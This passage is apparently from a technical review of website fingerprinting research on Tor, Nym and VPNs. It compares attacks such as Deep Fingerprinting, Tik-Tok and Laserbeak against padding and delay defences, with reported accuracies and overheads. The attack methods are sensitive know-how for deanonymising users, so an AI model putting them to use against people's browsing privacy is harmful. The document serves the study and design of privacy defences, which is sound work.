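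| WTF-PAD | 64% | 0% | 16.0% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 60.8% | 90.7% |
| Walkie-Talkie | 31% | 34% | 20.2% | 38.4% | 7.0% | 45.8% | 49.7% |
| BuFLO | 246% | 137% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 13.1% | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| Tamaraw | 328% | 242% | 9.7% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 12.9% | 11.8% |

Against WTF-PAD, the nearest-neighbour attack was right 16% of the time, almost exactly as Juarez and colleagues had reported. Every other attack in the table was right at least 60% of the time. The original figure was a sound measurement of one attack's performance, but it gave almost no indication of how much information the padded traces still contained. A defence tuned to today's attacker will score well wherever that attacker is weak, and the next attacker may not have the same weaknesses.

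Deep learning was only part of the reason for the defeat. k-fingerprinting had scored 30% against Hayes and Danezis's version of adaptive padding and now scored 69%. Sirinam and Juarez attribute the increase partly to the larger number of visits per site. An attacker using this older method would have overcome much of WTF-PAD's apparent protection just by collecting more data. On the same data, the new network added another 22 points. Its advantage depends on a large training set, as Bhat (2018) noted that Deep Fingerprinting did about as well as CUMUL with a small one.

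In an open-world test with 20,000 unmonitored sites, Deep Fingerprinting detected 68% of visits to monitored sites when WTF-PAD defended the traffic, with 96% precision. On undefended traffic, it detected 94%, with 99% precision.

Walkie-Talkie held up much better. The network's accuracy was 49.7%, just under the 50% ceiling, and rose to 98.4% when Sirinam and Juarez allowed it two guesses. It could evidently identify the pair of sites but only guess which one the user had visited. This result is more durable than WTF-PAD's, but the protection is weak, because anything else the attacker knows, such as the user's language, may reveal which site she visited. The ceiling also depends on strict pairing, and accuracy rose to 87.2% when each visit used a randomly chosen decoy instead. Someone would also have to keep the list of page patterns up to date and send it to every user.

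Wang and Goldberg simulated Walkie-Talkie's padding on traffic from a modified browser, and so did Sirinam and Juarez. K-fingerprinting scored 7% in one of the simulations and 41% in the other. *Tik-Tok* reports the first experiments on a full implementation.

The main results have held up in a replication. Fung, Swisher and colleagues rebuilt the network for *Reproducing Deep Fingerprinting*, a Stanford class project, and ran it on the original traces. It was right 96.1% of the time without a defence, 89.5% with WTF-PAD and 46.1% with Walkie-Talkie. Its accuracy against Tamaraw was 26.1%, more than double the original figure, and they do not explain the difference. However, a network trained on the original traces failed almost completely on traffic from 2026.

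### What the padding left behind

WTF-PAD changes the number of packets and breaks up long pauses, which disturbs many of the hand-built features. But like any padding-only defence, it leaves the real packets unchanged. It adds dummy packets at random, mostly in quiet periods, so many stretches of the original trace stay nearly intact. Sirinam and Juarez think their network recognised the site from these stretches. *Tik-Tok* found that an attacker who also uses timing can do even better against WTF-PAD.

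Sirinam and Juarez did not test their explanation directly. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Local Order Matters*, with an experiment on FRONT, a later padding-only defence that puts most of its dummy packets near the start of a trace. They trained a small convolutional network, with about 95,000 parameters, on packet directions in traces from 95 sites, and compared it with simplified versions of k-fingerprinting, CUMUL and the nearest-neighbour attack on the same traces.

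Without a defence, the network was right 94.1% of the time and the best hand-built attack, a version of k-fingerprinting, was right 92.3% of the time. FRONT cut the network's accuracy to 54.2% and the hand-built attack's to 38.5%, widening the gap between them from about 2 points to nearly 16. Xu and colleagues then shuffled the packets within each FRONT trace and retrained the network. Shuffling preserved each trace's length and the number of packets in each direction, but accuracy dropped to 7.6%, compared with about 1% for blind guessing. Almost all of what the network had learned therefore depended on packet order, which FRONT had only partly disguised.

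The experiment doesn't show whether short or long patterns matter, since shuffling destroys both. The network also needed a long stretch of each trace. It was right 27.6% of the time when given the first 1,000 cells, compared with 54.6% when given 5,000 in the same series of tests.

The 16-point gap also does not measure deep learning's advantage over the best hand-built attacks, because Xu and colleagues tested altered versions of those attacks. Their version of k-fingerprinting had 53 features, about a third of the original number, and their version of CUMUL used a random forest instead of a support vector machine. These versions still used some information about order, such as burst sizes, so the comparison was not simply between order and counts. The test used a closed world and a single defence, and none of the attacks could use timing.

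Sirinam and Juarez reported their findings to the Tor Project, whose developers became concerned about relying on WTF-PAD. Rimmer and colleagues had already suggested that defenders try to mislead the attacker's neural network with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. That is much harder with web traffic than with a photograph, because Tor has to choose its dummy packets while the page is still loading, before it knows the rest of the trace.

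## 2019 to 2024: when defenders learned too

WTF-PAD failed because a neural network could still recognise stretches of real traffic among the dummy packets. Over the next five years, some defenders made padding more random, and others made traffic fit standard patterns. Several trained neural networks, and one trained its network directly against a model of the attacker.

### Random fronts and standard surges

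Gong and Wang (2020) say in *Zero-delay Lightweight Defenses against Website Fingerprinting* that the first few seconds of a page load reveal the most about the site. Their padding-only defence, FRONT, puts most of its dummy packets there and changes its pattern at every visit. The user's computer picks a random number of dummies, up to a fixed maximum, and a random window of 1 to 14 seconds. It then draws a sending time for each dummy from a Rayleigh distribution, which rises quickly, peaks at the end of the window and falls slowly. About 40% of the dummies are due before the peak. A relay makes its own draws for traffic in the other direction. When the page has loaded, both ends discard any unsent dummies.

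With a maximum of 1,700 dummies each way, FRONT added 33% more data, the same as WTF-PAD on those traces. In an open-world test, Deep Fingerprinting identified 71% of visits to monitored sites with FRONT, 82% with WTF-PAD and 96% with no defence. Raising the maximum to 2,500 increased the overhead to 49% and cut the detection rate to 59%. When Gong and Wang held back all the dummies for ten seconds, which exposed the start of each trace, detection rose from 59% to 71%.

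Attackers had meanwhile begun to use timing. *Tik-Tok* used the same kind of network as Deep Fingerprinting but multiplied each packet's direction by its time, so an incoming packet at 0.21 seconds becomes −0.21 instead of −1. On WTF-PAD traffic this raised open-world precision by 2% and recall by 6%. The gains are small, but timing is hard to disguise. Cui and colleagues note that it depends on the network and the server, and that defences which alter it often slow the page down.

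Holland and Hopper (2020), in *RegulaTor*, accepted a little delay. They noticed that downloads over Tor arrive in surges, each with a sudden rush of packets that soon dies away. A constant-rate defence suits this badly, since it holds packets back during the rush and sends mostly dummies afterwards. RegulaTor instead gives every surge the same shape. When one arrives, the relay starts sending at R packets per second and then slows down:

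rate after t seconds = R × Dᵗ

In the main configuration, a surge starts at 277 packets per second (R) and the rate is multiplied by 0.94 (D) every second, so after ten seconds it has fallen to 149. The relay sends a dummy when it has no real packet waiting, until it has used up a randomly chosen budget of dummies. Real packets that arrive too fast wait in a queue. If the queue exceeds 3.55 times the current rate, which is about 530 packets at the ten-second mark, the relay starts a new surge at full speed. The user's computer sends about one packet for every four that the relay schedules, so the outgoing traffic reveals little beyond what the incoming traffic already does.

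Holland and Hopper tuned RegulaTor, a defence with no neural network, against the Tik-Tok attack. A search program tried many combinations of settings and scored each on added data, added delay and Tik-Tok's accuracy. The best settings held Tik-Tok to 25% accuracy on 95 sites, with 80% more data and an estimated 7% delay. A lighter version held it to 35%, with 48% more data and 9% delay. On the same traces, FRONT sent 119% more data, and Tik-Tok was still 66% accurate. (The same FRONT setting had added 49% on Gong and Wang's traces, because their pages were about twice as large.) When Holland and Hopper ran RegulaTor on the live Tor network, the delay was 14%, about double their estimate.

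### Small changes meant to fool a network

Adversarial examples seemed to offer a defense with less overhead. In *Mockingbird*, Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019) adapted a standard method from image recognition to web traffic. They lengthened some of a trace's bursts with dummy packets until a classifier misclassified it. Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy fell from 98% to 3%, but when they retrained the attack on the altered traces, its accuracy rose to 97%.

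In image classification, whoever makes an adversarial example usually faces an already trained classifier. In website fingerprinting, the attacker can train her classifier after the defence comes out, which Rahman and colleagues call "the advantage of going second".

Mockingbird is designed to leave the attacker less to learn. It picks a random set of traces from other sites, chooses the one closest to the trace it has to defend, and lengthens bursts step by step to approach it. It uses a classifier only to determine when to stop, which is when the classifier no longer confidently assigns the trace to the right site. If progress stalls, Mockingbird draws a new set of targets. Because the targets are random, the changes depend much less on the weak points of one particular classifier. Attacks retrained on the defended traffic identified the right site 42 to 58% of the time, and the defense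 had a bandwidth overhead of 58%. The best attack reached 72% when allowed two guesses.

Mockingbird needs the whole trace before it can start, so it cannot run on a live connection. In *Surakav*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested other researchers' perturbation method, which doesn't need the whole trace. It cut the attacker's detection rate by 94% if she had trained only on undefended traffic, but by 4% if she had trained on defended traffic.

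*A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021) proposed Dolos, a defence meant to withstand attackers who retrain. Dolos uses a secret held by the user to compute patches of dummy packets in advance. The paper reports more than 94% protection. But an attacker can train on patches made with her own secrets, so Dolos works only as long as that training doesn't help her much against the user's patches.

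### Surakav and DeTorrent

Gong and colleagues' own defence, Surakav, makes real traffic follow the pattern of an invented page load. It creates these patterns with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into imitation traces, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The researchers added a third network, a version of Deep Fingerprinting, to check that an imitation of a given site looked like that site. With this check, a classifier trained on real traces assigned 90% of the imitations to the intended site, compared with 13% without it.

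During a visit, the generator supplies a list of burst sizes to follow. The user's software waits a random time, at most a tenth of a second, before each outgoing burst. It then sends the waiting data, adding dummy cells or holding back real ones only as needed to keep the burst close to the listed size. If the list calls for 50 cells and the tolerance is 40%, the burst must contain 30 to 70 cells. If 20 real cells are waiting, the software adds ten dummies. If there are 55, it sends them unchanged, and if there are 100, it sends 70 and keeps 30 for later. The relay at the other end follows the same rule for its replies, but sometimes skips a burst when it has no real data.

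Gong and colleagues tested the Surakav defense on the live Tor network with 100 monitored sites and 60,000 others. At a tolerance of 40%, Surakav added 81% more data and 17% more time, and the Deep Fingerprinting attack detected 8% of monitored visits. The Tamaraw defense added 121% more data and 26% more time, yet the same attack detected 15%. At a tolerance of 60%, Surakav added 55% more data and 16% more time, and detection rose to 39%.

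*DeTorrent* (Holland, Oh and colleagues, 2023) also trains two competing networks, but the contest is over whether padding hides the site rather than whether a trace looks real, as in Surakav. One network generates the padding and the other plays the attacker. The defence only adds dummy packets. It divides the first 50 seconds of a visit into 256 time slots, short at first and longer later. For each slot, the generator decides how many dummy packets to send, based on the real packets in the previous slot, the time elapsed and some random numbers.

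The obvious way to train this pair is to have the attacking network name the site. Holland and colleagues found that this produced a poor defence. The generator learned to push each trace just past the line where the attacking network would change its answer, and the attacking network could undo the effect by retraining. So they first trained a separate network to place every undefended trace at a point in space, with visits to the same site close together. The attacking network then had to guess that point from the padded trace:

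error = distance between D(x + G(z, x)) and E(x)

Here x is the real trace, z the random numbers, G the padding, E(x) the true point, and D the attacking network's guess. Training alternates between the attacking network, which reduces the error, and the generator, which increases it.

On 95 sites with 200 visits each, the Tik-Tok attack identified the correct site 31.9% of the time against DeTorrent, which had an overhead of 99%, and 42.4% of the time against FRONT, which had an overhead of 95%. On a second collection, with 1,000 visits to each site's home page, its accuracy against DeTorrent was 79.5%. Holland and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of examples and the smaller variety of pages within each site.

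They also tried an attacker who pads every training trace ten times, with fresh random numbers each time. This raised Tik-Tok's accuracy on the first collection from 31.9% to 48.2%. The attacker needs more computing but no extra visits to the sites.

### Better ways to read a padded trace

Later attacks gave the network the trace in a different form. *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025) describes two of the strongest. One, Robust Fingerprinting, divides a visit into 44-millisecond slots, counts the packets in each direction in every slot, and feeds the counts to a four-layer convolutional network.

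Random padding disrupts the table of counts less than the list of directions that Deep Fingerprinting takes as input. In the list, each dummy packet moves every later packet down a place, so the shifts add up over the trace. In the table, each dummy only adds one to a single slot. Small variations in timing also matter less, because a packet that arrives a few milliseconds late usually falls in the same slot.

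Laserbeak gives its network several descriptions of the trace at once, called channels, including the packets' times, their directions and the edges of bursts. It also uses attention, which lets a network relate any two parts of its input, however far apart. In the doctoral thesis *Tor Traffic Analysis*, Holland (2024) likewise combined convolution and attention with several channels, and found that this greatly improved accuracy on defended traffic. The thesis also covers RegulaTor and DeTorrent, so Holland was improving attacks and defences at the same time.

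Khajavi and Wang collected the highest published accuracy against each of the main defences. The table below shows their figures alongside early results.

| Defence | Early result | Attack used | Strongest published accuracy | Attack used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | 17% | Nearest neighbour | 96.6% | Robust Fingerprinting |
| FRONT | 59 to 71% (open world) | Deep Fingerprinting | 95.9% | Laserbeak |
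| Surakav | 31% | Tik-Tok | 81.5% | Laserbeak |
| RegulaTor | 25% | Tik-Tok | 67.4% | Robust Fingerprinting |
| Tamaraw | 9% | Nearest neighbour | 25.3% | Laserbeak |

Better attacks account for only part of these increases. Khajavi and Wang's table does not give the traces or the defence settings behind each figure, and both affect the results. DeTorrent's two results differ by 48 points with the same attack and a similar overhead. Surakav's 31% comes from a closed-world test with a tolerance of 40%. When Gong and colleagues loosened the tolerance to 60%, their own attacks already reached about 56%. Training time also makes a difference. Holland and Hopper measured Tik-Tok at 78% against FRONT with a maximum of 1,700 dummies. Holland and colleagues repeated the test on the same collection with the same FRONT setting, but trained the attack for longer, and got 85%.

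Still, these caveats are unlikely to account for results of 67 to 97% against every defence in the table except Tamaraw, the only one of the five with a proven limit on the attacker's accuracy. Khajavi and Wang conclude that later attacks usually defeat defences without such a limit. Defences that only add padding did worst. The attacker made more mistakes against RegulaTor and Surakav, which also delay real packets, and RegulaTor did better than Surakav without using a neural network. How a defence alters the traffic may therefore matter more than whether a person or a network designed it, although five defences tested under different conditions are weak evidence.

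Khajavi and Wang also list 93.9% accuracy for Robust Fingerprinting against Walkie-Talkie, which supposedly has a ceiling of 50%. The attack's use of timing could explain the figure, or the test could have used the variant with random padding, which doesn't guarantee that ceiling.

### Why training against an attacker does not settle the contest

Write acc(A, D) for the accuracy of attacker A on traffic with defence D. A designer who tunes a defence until one known attack, A₀, does badly is looking for

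the D that minimises acc(A₀, D)

The user needs protection from whoever comes along, which means finding

the D that minimises the largest acc(A, D) over all attackers A

Defending against the best attacker is much harder than defending against a particular attacker A₀, and success against A₀ is weak evidence of success against the best one. If A₀ is right 10% of the time, the best attacker is right at least that often, but could be right 95% of the time.

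DeTorrent's training is meant to address the harder problem by improving the attacker along with the defence. But when the two sides take turns improving, they may never settle. For example, a defender might have two ways of padding, P and Q, and an attacker might be able to train a classifier for either. The invented figures below are the attacker's accuracy.

| | Classifier trained for P | Classifier trained for Q |
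|---|---|---|
| Defender uses P | 90% | 10% |
| Defender uses Q | 10% | 90% |

Suppose the defender starts with defense P. The attacker trains for P and is right 90% of the time. The defender's best reply is to switch to defense Q, which cuts the attacker's accuracy to 10%. The attacker retrains for Q and is back at 90%, so the defender returns to P. The contest never settles, even though each side always makes the best reply to the other's last move. A paper published after any of the defender's switches could report a drop from 90% to 10%.

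If the defender tosses a fair coin before each visit to choose between P and Q, a classifier trained for P is right 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of the time, and so is one trained for Q. The attacker gains nothing by switching, even if she knows about the coin. Any other mix is worse for the defender. If he uses P 60% of the time, she trains for P and is right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% of the time. The value of this game is therefore 50%. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game between two opposed players with a finite list of moves has such a value.

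However, the coin gives this protection only because the attacker has just two classifiers to choose from. In practice, she can train a single classifier on traffic padded in both ways. If that classifier is right 80% of the time against both P and Q, no mix of the two can bring her accuracy below 80%.

Randomness helps against an attacker who retrains only if it makes different sites produce the same traces. Suppose site A always sends one burst and site B two, and the defence tosses a coin to decide whether to add another. Site A then produces one or two bursts, and site B two or three. One burst still means A, and three mean B. The attacker has to guess only when she sees two bursts, which happens on half of all visits if the sites are equally popular. The best possible classifier is therefore right 75% of the time, which is the Bayes limit for this defence.

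Real defences show a similar effect. Holland and colleagues compared Spring and Interspace, two padding-only defences that an evolutionary search had produced to defeat Deep Fingerprinting. Spring pads every visit in much the same way, while Interspace picks one of several strategies at random and varies its settings. The Tik-Tok attack was right 51% of the time against Spring and 45% against Interspace, at similar overheads. Randomness helped, but most of what Tik-Tok had learned from one visit evidently still applied to the next.

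The attacking network inside DeTorrent's training is also weaker than an attacker who trains after the defence is released. It has one design, works from counts of incoming packets, and updates once for every update of the generator. After release, the generator stays fixed, while attackers can try other designs, add timing and train for as long as they like. The increase from 31.9% to 48.2% came from extra copies of the training traces alone. Later researchers gave the attacker an effectively unlimited supply of them.

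### The case for learned defences

Defenders still gained from using machine learning, because a search can find padding patterns that protect better for the same overhead, at least against the attacks available at the time. When Holland and colleagues ran DeTorrent with less padding, at an overhead of 54%, Tik-Tok was right 44% of the time. Against FRONT, at an overhead of 60%, it was right 54% of the time. More padding brought diminishing returns. Raising DeTorrent's overhead from about 40% to about 210% cut Tik-Tok's accuracy from 53% to 21%.

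A learned defence is also fairly easy to update when websites change. Gong and colleagues trained Surakav's generator in six hours on one consumer graphics card and compressed it to 3.4 megabytes. They estimated that sending a new generator to 2.56 million users every 30 days would take 1.3% of the bandwidth that Tor's directory servers already use. But attackers can download each new generator too.

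A defence trained on one set of sites can also protect others. Holland and colleagues trained DeTorrent on 50 sites and used it to defend 45 different ones. The Tik-Tok attack's accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 39.6% when they trained DeTorrent on those 45 sites. This is an advantage over supersequences and Walkie-Talkie, which need a record of every page they protect.

The approach also applies to flow correlation, an attack in which an eavesdropper watching both ends of Tor matches incoming and outgoing traffic to learn who is visiting what. Holland and colleagues trained a version of DeTorrent specifically against this attack. When set to make one false match per 100,000 pairs of unrelated connections, the attack found about 12% of the true pairs in traffic defended by DeTorrent, and 29% with the next-best defence.

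The version trained against website fingerprinting worked almost as well against flow correlation. With one false match per 10,000, the attack found 32% of true pairs against it and 30% against the flow-correlation version. The flow-correlation version was less successful against website fingerprinting, where Tik-Tok was right 46% of the time, slightly more often than against FRONT's random padding.

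## 2025 and 2026: what protection costs against a fully trained attacker

The highest published accuracies against each defence came from tests with different traces, settings and training times, so they give only a rough idea of which defence protects best for its overhead. Pulls and colleagues removed most of these differences by rebuilding seven defences in one program, tuning them on one collection of traces and running the same five attacks against each. They then repeated the test with attackers who trained until further training stopped helping.

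### Seven defences, five attacks

The BigEnough collection covers 95 sites, with ten pages from each site and twenty visits to each page, so blind guessing is right about 1% of the time. FRONT, Interspace, Break-Pad and a new defence called ephemeral padding only add padding. RegulaTor, Tamaraw and the new ephemeral blocking also delay real packets. The attacks were Deep Fingerprinting, Robust Fingerprinting, Laserbeak, Laserbeak without attention, and a version of Deep Fingerprinting that uses Laserbeak's richer description of the trace.

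In the first test, each attack went through the defended training traces 30 times, which took Laserbeak about half an hour. In the second, the program reapplied the defence every time an attack trained on a trace, so a random defence produced new padding. Training ended when accuracy on held-back traces had not improved for 32 rounds. The whole test took 27 days, but training Laserbeak once against one defence took between four and ten hours on a single graphics card.

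The table gives the results for a link with unlimited capacity.

| Defence | Extra data | Extra delay | Laserbeak, standard training | Laserbeak, unlimited training | Best of the five attacks, unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Break-Pad | 75% | 0% | 89.8% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Interspace | 56% | 0% | 88.3% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| FRONT | 73% | 0% | 87.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
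| Ephemeral padding | 59% | 0% | 75.2% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Ephemeral blocking | 98% | 68% | 25.2% | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| RegulaTor | 90% | 8% | 47.4% | 73.5% | 77.7% |
| Tamaraw | 129% | 73% | 30.7% | 39.0% | 44.8% |

Padding alone gave little protection against an attacker with unlimited training. Ephemeral padding, the best of the four padding-only defences, reduced the attacker's accuracy by three or four points.

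Unlimited training also reversed the ranking of ephemeral blocking and Tamaraw. With standard training, ephemeral blocking looked better: attack accuracy was 25% against it and 31% against Tamaraw, and it used less data. With unlimited training, Laserbeak was right 72% of the time against ephemeral blocking and 39% against Tamaraw. This is probably because an attack with unlimited training learns from many versions of the same random padding, and Tamaraw has no random padding.

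Tamaraw adds 129% more data and 73% more time, so a 2-megabyte page that normally loads in 10 seconds would take 4.6 megabytes and 17.3 seconds. When Pulls and colleagues capped the link at each trace's own highest packet rate, the added delay rose to 147%, which would bring the page's load time to nearly 25 seconds. These overheads are averages over the whole collection, so a particular page could do much better or worse.

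### A fresh defence for every connection

An ephemeral defence consists of small programs at both ends of a connection, each with three or four states. In each state, a program schedules a dummy packet or, in the blocking version, may briefly hold back outgoing traffic. Events such as a packet arriving move the program between states. A generator chooses the actions, waiting times and transition probabilities at random, tries the result on about ten to sixteen recorded page loads, and keeps it if the overhead falls within set limits.

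This search never tests whether a particular defence hides anything. Pulls and colleagues used two of the attacks to tune the generator's settings, but they relied on variety for protection. They generated 1,000 defences and mixed the defences' programs, running one or two at each end, to get 100,000 of about 250 billion possible combinations.

An ephemeral defence is only partly like a cryptographic key. A classifier can learn what thousands of random defences have in common and apply it to one it has never seen, whereas someone who tries to decrypt a message with a slightly wrong key gets nothing useful.

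Pulls and colleagues also tested each trained attack against the defences it had not trained on. With unlimited training on ephemeral padding, Laserbeak was right 93% of the time on Interspace traffic and 88% on Break-Pad traffic. When trained only on undefended traffic, it was right 1 or 2% of the time on both. The ephemeral defences were excellent training material because they were so varied. But the attack trained on them did no better than guessing against Tamaraw, because a constant-rate stream looks nothing like randomly padded traffic.

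Ephemeral defences are nonetheless in everyday use. Mullvad, which sells a virtual private network (VPN), offers them as an optional feature of its app. A VPN sends all of a user's traffic through the provider's server in an encrypted tunnel. The feature uses three methods, constant packet sizes, random background traffic and distortion of traffic patterns, according to the company's description, *DAITA*. The first version came out in May 2024, according to TechRadar's *Mullvad VPN promises to be even better at protecting you*. CyberInsider reported that the second version significantly reduced the bandwidth overhead and gave each session its own configuration.

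When a user connects, the server picks a defence from a large database and sends it to the app. Pulls and colleagues, whose research Mullvad helped to fund, report that the feature has thousands of daily users, and they take the growth in that number as a sign that the overhead is acceptable. But these users chose to switch the feature on, so they may tolerate more delay than most people. The accuracies in the table don't apply directly to Mullvad, whose settings differ from those in the test. Pulls and colleagues expect the feature to protect better than an ordinary tunnel, but warn that it probably makes the VPN easier for a censor to recognise and block.

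### When a page ends, and when the web changes

Tamaraw's proof assumes that both ends can detect when a page has finished loading. Pulls and colleagues' version can only estimate this, so it stops after two seconds without a real packet.

Since the packets leave at a constant rate, the paper attributes all the remaining leakage to the end of the trace. That leakage was enough for the best attack to reach 45%, or 51% on the capped link. The relay sends a packet every 5 milliseconds and pads the total to a multiple of 100 packets, so the length of a download can still vary in steps of half a second. The stopping rule may reveal more, because if a page pauses for over two seconds while loading, the eavesdropper could see the stream stop and start again.

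These results don't contradict the proof, because the number of pages that end up with identical traces depends on the settings, the sites and how the defence stops. Some of the leakage may also come from this version of Tamaraw. In earlier tests on the same collection, Laserbeak's accuracy was about 20 points lower against both Tamaraw and RegulaTor. Pulls and colleagues think their own implementations probably explain the difference. RegulaTor in particular fits badly into the framework they used.

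They next applied the same defences, without retuning them, to the traces that Gong and colleagues had collected for Surakav, which covered 100 visits to the front page of each of 100 sites. With standard training, Laserbeak's accuracy against RegulaTor rose from 47% to 88%. RegulaTor gave almost no protection against Robust Fingerprinting, which reached 94% accuracy, compared with 95% on undefended traffic.

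Part of the increase is unrelated to tuning, because recognising one front page from many examples is easier than recognising any of ten pages from a few examples each. But Laserbeak's accuracy against Tamaraw rose only from 31% to 33% on the same traces. RegulaTor depends on a schedule fitted to the typical shape of a download, and the new downloads had a different shape. Tamaraw's fixed rates also fitted the new traffic less well, but the result there was extra delay, which rose from 73% to 126%. Ephemeral blocking fell between the two, with Laserbeak's accuracy rising from 25% to 56% and the delay from 68% to 90%.

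### The anonymity trilemma

Every defence that still gave substantial protection against an attacker with unlimited training delayed real packets. A theoretical result seems to explain why. *Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2017) showed that a system for anonymous communication can have at most two of three properties: strong anonymity, low bandwidth overhead and low delay. Strong anonymity means that an eavesdropper who watches the whole network has only a negligible chance of working out who is communicating.

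For example, suppose a network has 100 users who take turns sending real messages, one per second in total. If the network delivers each message at once and nobody else sends anything, the eavesdropper can see who sent it. To hide each sender among all 100 users, the network could collect messages for 100 seconds and release them together, or the other 99 users could each send a dummy message every second. As a compromise, the network could collect messages for ten seconds, while ten users send real messages and the other 90 send one dummy each. That reduces the dummies from 99 per real message to nine, but messages wait for up to ten seconds.

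The original result left out systems in which users help to hide one another. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2020) added them in *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* and found that these systems can achieve better anonymity than the first result predicted. They still do not escape the trade-off, as the paper's subtitle, "User Coordination is not enough", indicates.

Website fingerprinting is a different problem, however, because the eavesdropper watches only one connection and already knows whose it is. The trilemma also concerns anonymity that fails with negligible probability, while a Tor user might be satisfied if an attacker were right 10% of the time. The trilemma therefore doesn't establish the minimum overhead needed to cut an attacker's accuracy to 10% or 40%. The minimum that Cai and colleagues calculated in 2014 is more relevant, but it counts only added data, not delay.

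The trilemma allows a traffic defence to avoid much delay by sending extra data instead. Suppose the 2-megabyte page downloads at up to 1 megabyte per second for short periods. A constant stream at that speed would almost never delay a packet, but over ten seconds it would send 10 megabytes, an overhead of 400%. Pulls and colleagues think good protection seems to need some delay and some extra data, but they leave open whether an efficient padding-only defence exists.

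### Adaptive Tamaraw

Tamaraw wastes data and time partly because it uses the same two sending rates for every page. Khajavi and Wang designed Adaptive Tamaraw to start with general rates and switch to more efficient ones once it has a rough estimate of what is loading.

Before anyone uses the defence, a program sorts each page's recorded traces into at most six recurring patterns, because one page can load in several distinct ways, for example with different advertisements. It then puts patterns from different pages into groups of at least k, chosen so that an attacker who knew the group would still have trouble identifying the page. Each group gets its own pair of sending rates, which must add less overhead to the group's traces than the general pair would.

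During a visit, a neural network guesses the page from the traffic so far, a smaller classifier guesses the pattern, and the two guesses together determine a group. The defence may switch to the group's rates only at one fixed moment, and if that moment passes, the visit can no longer join the group. Without this rule, the time of the switch could identify a page within the group. In one test the defence picked the right group for 81% of visits and a wrong one for 9%, and stayed with the general rates for the remaining 10%.

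The switch does reveal the group. When Khajavi and Wang tested an attacker who looked only at the time of the switch and the new rates, about 96% of the visits that shared both belonged to a single group. They therefore assume in their security bound that the attacker knows the group. As in ordinary Tamaraw, visits within a group that end at the same padded length look identical, so the bound is the Bayes limit for each group, averaged over the groups.

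The table gives the bound for three settings on traces from 95 sites, with overheads averaged over 33 pairs of general rates. The defence pads the packet count to a multiple of L.

| Setting | Bound on any attacker's accuracy | Tamaraw, data and delay | Adaptive Tamaraw, data and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, L = 100 | about 75% | 158%, 83% | 136%, 68% |
| k = 7, L = 100 | about 45% | 158%, 83% | 144%, 74% |
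| k = 30, L = 1,000 | below 17% | 258%, 199% | 248%, 150% |

Khajavi and Wang's headline result is a 99-percentage-point reduction in overhead, counting data and delay together. Data overhead falls from 258% to 223% and delay from 199% to 135%. This result uses L = 1,000 and groups of only two patterns, the size that gives the attacker the best odds. At k = 7 and L = 100, a setting they consider practical, the combined reduction is 23 points on these traces and 72 points on a second collection.

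These savings largely disappear on pages the defence has never seen. Khajavi and Wang prepared the defence on about half of the 95 sites and tested it on the rest. They compared the settings that added the least data while keeping the delay within a given limit. With at most 10% delay, ordinary Tamaraw needed 279% more data, while Adaptive Tamaraw needed 227% more on familiar pages and 277% more on unfamiliar ones. With up to 45% delay, ordinary Tamaraw needed 124% more, and Adaptive Tamaraw needed 110% more on familiar pages and 119% more on unfamiliar ones. Most people visit far more pages than anyone could record in advance, so the smaller savings are probably closer to what a Tor user would get.

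An attacker can get almost everything the bound allows. Khajavi and Wang ran four attacks against four versions of the defence with different sending rates. One of them, Robust Fingerprinting, was right 33 to 40% of the time, within two to five points of the bound in every case. The calculation of the bound uses recorded traces, whose end is known, so it does not include the leak that Pulls and colleagues found when a program had to guess where a page ended.

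### A mix network and a video defence

Tor forwards packets as soon as it can. Nym, a newer anonymity network, delays each packet for a random time at three relays called mix nodes, and sends dummy traffic from the user's computer. In *Website fingerprinting on Nym*, Jollès, Wicky and colleagues tested whether these measures, which Nym's designers intended for messaging, also hide which websites a user visits. They measured the Tik-Tok attack by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect attack. On 58 sites, the attack scored 0.95 over Tor and 0.87 over a small Nym test network. It scored 0.71 on the live Nym network, mainly because packets there often arrived late or out of order.

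The delays added by the mix nodes helped the attacker. With dummy traffic switched off, the Tik-Tok attack scored 0.91 with no added delay and 0.98 with an average delay of 100 milliseconds at each node. Without the delay, requests and replies overlap differently on every visit. A longer delay separates them, so the packets pass the eavesdropper in nearly the same order each time.

Jollès and colleagues then simulated two defences for Nym. WTF4Nym adds fake bursts modelled on real web traffic. POISS-OFF, the stronger of the two, sends a steady stream in both directions while a page loads, then continues until the stream's duration is a multiple of seven seconds. The table applies their median overheads for each system, relative to a direct connection, to a 2-megabyte page that would load directly in two seconds.

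| System | Tik-Tok F1 score | Data | Loading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor, no defence | 0.95 | 3.1 MB | 7.6 s |
| Tor with FRONT | 0.65 | 5.7 MB | 7.6 s |
| Tor with Tamaraw | 0.06 | 7.4 MB | 25.4 s |
| Nym, default settings | 0.87 | 9.1 MB | 9.6 s |
| Nym with WTF4Nym | 0.39 | 10.4 MB | 9.6 s |
| Nym with POISS-OFF | 0.06 | 18.1 MB | 16.6 s |

POISS-OFF and Tamaraw gave the same protection. POISS-OFF was faster but used more than twice the data, partly because a Nym packet is nearly five times the size of a Tor cell. Jollès and colleagues did not give the attacker unlimited training, which has defeated padding like WTF4Nym's fake bursts elsewhere, so WTF4Nym's 0.39 is the least reliable figure in the table. Jollès and colleagues also report that Nym planned to put both defences into the network in the first half of 2026.

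Video is easier to fingerprint than web pages, and in some ways easier to defend. A player downloads a film in segments of a few seconds each, and the sequence of segment sizes identifies the film. Pulls and colleagues tested two attacks on 100 films streamed over a fast connection, and both were right almost every time. David Hasselquist and colleagues had designed a defence called Scrambler for this regular pattern of segments. It sends each segment at a fixed rate until at least 1,500 packets have gone out, then adds a random amount of padding.

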